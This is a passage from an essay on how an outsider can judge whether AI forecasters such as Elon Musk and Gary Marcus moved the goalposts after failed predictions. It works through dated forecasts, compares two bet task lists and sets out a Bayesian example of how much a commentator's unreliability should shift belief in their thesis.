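2. Look for the original version of the page in a web archive, such as the Wayback Machine. Then search what the person wrote between the two dates. You are looking for an open admission of the change, or for the new standard in a text older than the result.
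3. Read the person's own reply, if there is one. If it cites a dated text, check the text. If it only describes what the person remembers thinking, give it little weight.
4. Spend as much time on the accuser, or on someone prominent on the accuser's side, and be equally strict.

Marcus's charge that Musk quietly pushed back his date from 2025 to 2027 is a good test case. Marcus quotes both forecasts, from April 2024 and August 2026, and writes that pushing back the date was "essentially" all Musk did. That isn't quite right, because the old forecast was only for AI smarter than any one human, while the new one is for superhuman performance at everything except physical work.

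An earlier forecast, the one that prompted the 2022 bet offer, gave 2029 as the date. Musk later changed the date to 2025 and then to 2027, though he described the goal differently each time. He seems to have made a fresh guess each time rather than repeatedly delaying one promise. This also gives him several chances to be right. If AI reaches the level he described by 2029, he can quote his 2022 forecast and let people forget the other two. Writing down all three now would let an outsider point out the ones he leaves out.

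Musk didn't admit the earlier miss in his August 2026 post. The omission means little by itself, because the post was a one-sentence reply to another user on X, where few people would go over their old mistakes. It means more because he also hadn't revisited the old date when he made a new forecast in 2025. Musk may have ignored Marcus's offers to bet for many reasons, so his silence shouldn't count for or against him.

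The list of tasks that Marcus published with Wadhwa in 2022 differs from the one he and Miles Brundage agreed on in December 2024. The tasks about bug-free code and mathematical proofs are almost the same in both, but the second list omits the cooking task and adds prizewinning books, screenplays and scientific discoveries. It would be unfair to accuse Marcus of moving the goalposts because of these changes. The first list was for a bet about 2029, so he had no result to explain away when he wrote the second. Brundage, who was betting on AI, also accepted the new tasks.

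So the charge against Musk mostly holds up, and a similar charge against Marcus would not. Musk let one deadline pass and set another without comment. Strictly speaking, that isn't reinterpreting the failed forecast, and it is closer to the excuse Tetlock heard from experts who said the event would still happen later. Even if an outsider counts it as definitely a shift, the probability that Musk is unreliable would rise only to about 0.62 under the invented numbers.

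### The person and the thesis

How a forecaster behaves after a forecast fails is evidence about the forecaster, not about whether AI will be able to do every digital task by the end of 2027. A full apology from Musk in January 2026 would have improved his reputation without changing what AI could do. The failure itself does count against whatever theory implied the forecast.

In an example from Goldman, you are sitting in a parked car with your eyes closed, and you hear a man describe the make and color of each passing car. Then you open your eyes and see that he is wearing a blindfold. If he has just said that a red car went by, you no longer have a reason to believe him, but you haven't learned that the car was some other color.

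The same holds when an outsider only suspects that someone is unreliable. Suppose he knows nothing about a thesis and gives it a probability of 0.5. Reliable commentators endorse 75 percent of true theses and 25 percent of false ones, while unreliable commentators endorse half of each. If 40 percent of commentators are unreliable, one endorsement should raise his probability to 0.65. If he then becomes certain that the commentator moved the goalposts, it should fall to about 0.60, or to about 0.63 if the detection is error-prone. Even certainty that the commentator is unreliable should lower it only to 0.5. Someone who concludes from Marcus's omissions that AGI is near, or from a pessimist's evasions that AI is safe, has lowered the probability of the commentator's thesis too far.

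The outsider also shouldn't assume that people who reason badly about one question reason badly about all of them. *The General Factor Of Correctness*, a 2015 essay, explores this assumption with a half-serious plan to find economists who believed that people settled the Americas before the Clovis culture, when this was still a fringe idea, and invest in whatever they recommend. The plan should work at least a little if there is a general ability to pick out the truth. Yudkowsky's record is a reason for caution about that idea, because he was badly wrong about nanotechnology arriving by 2010 but gave better odds than Paul Christiano on AI winning gold at the Mathematical Olympiad. An outsider who catches a skeptic making excuses about image generators has learned more about how far to trust him on image generators than on whether AI can do scientific research.

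An outsider could learn more about a thesis from a pattern across many people. Defenders of a false thesis will probably make more failed predictions, and so have more to explain away. If someone checked twenty prominent skeptics and twenty prominent enthusiasts with equal care and found far more shifts on one side, that would be some evidence against that side's view. Nobody has made such a count for AI. It would have to adjust for the number of dated predictions each side had made, or the side that made more of them would look worse. Counting the failed predictions themselves would be simpler, and they are more direct evidence about the thesis than the excuses are.
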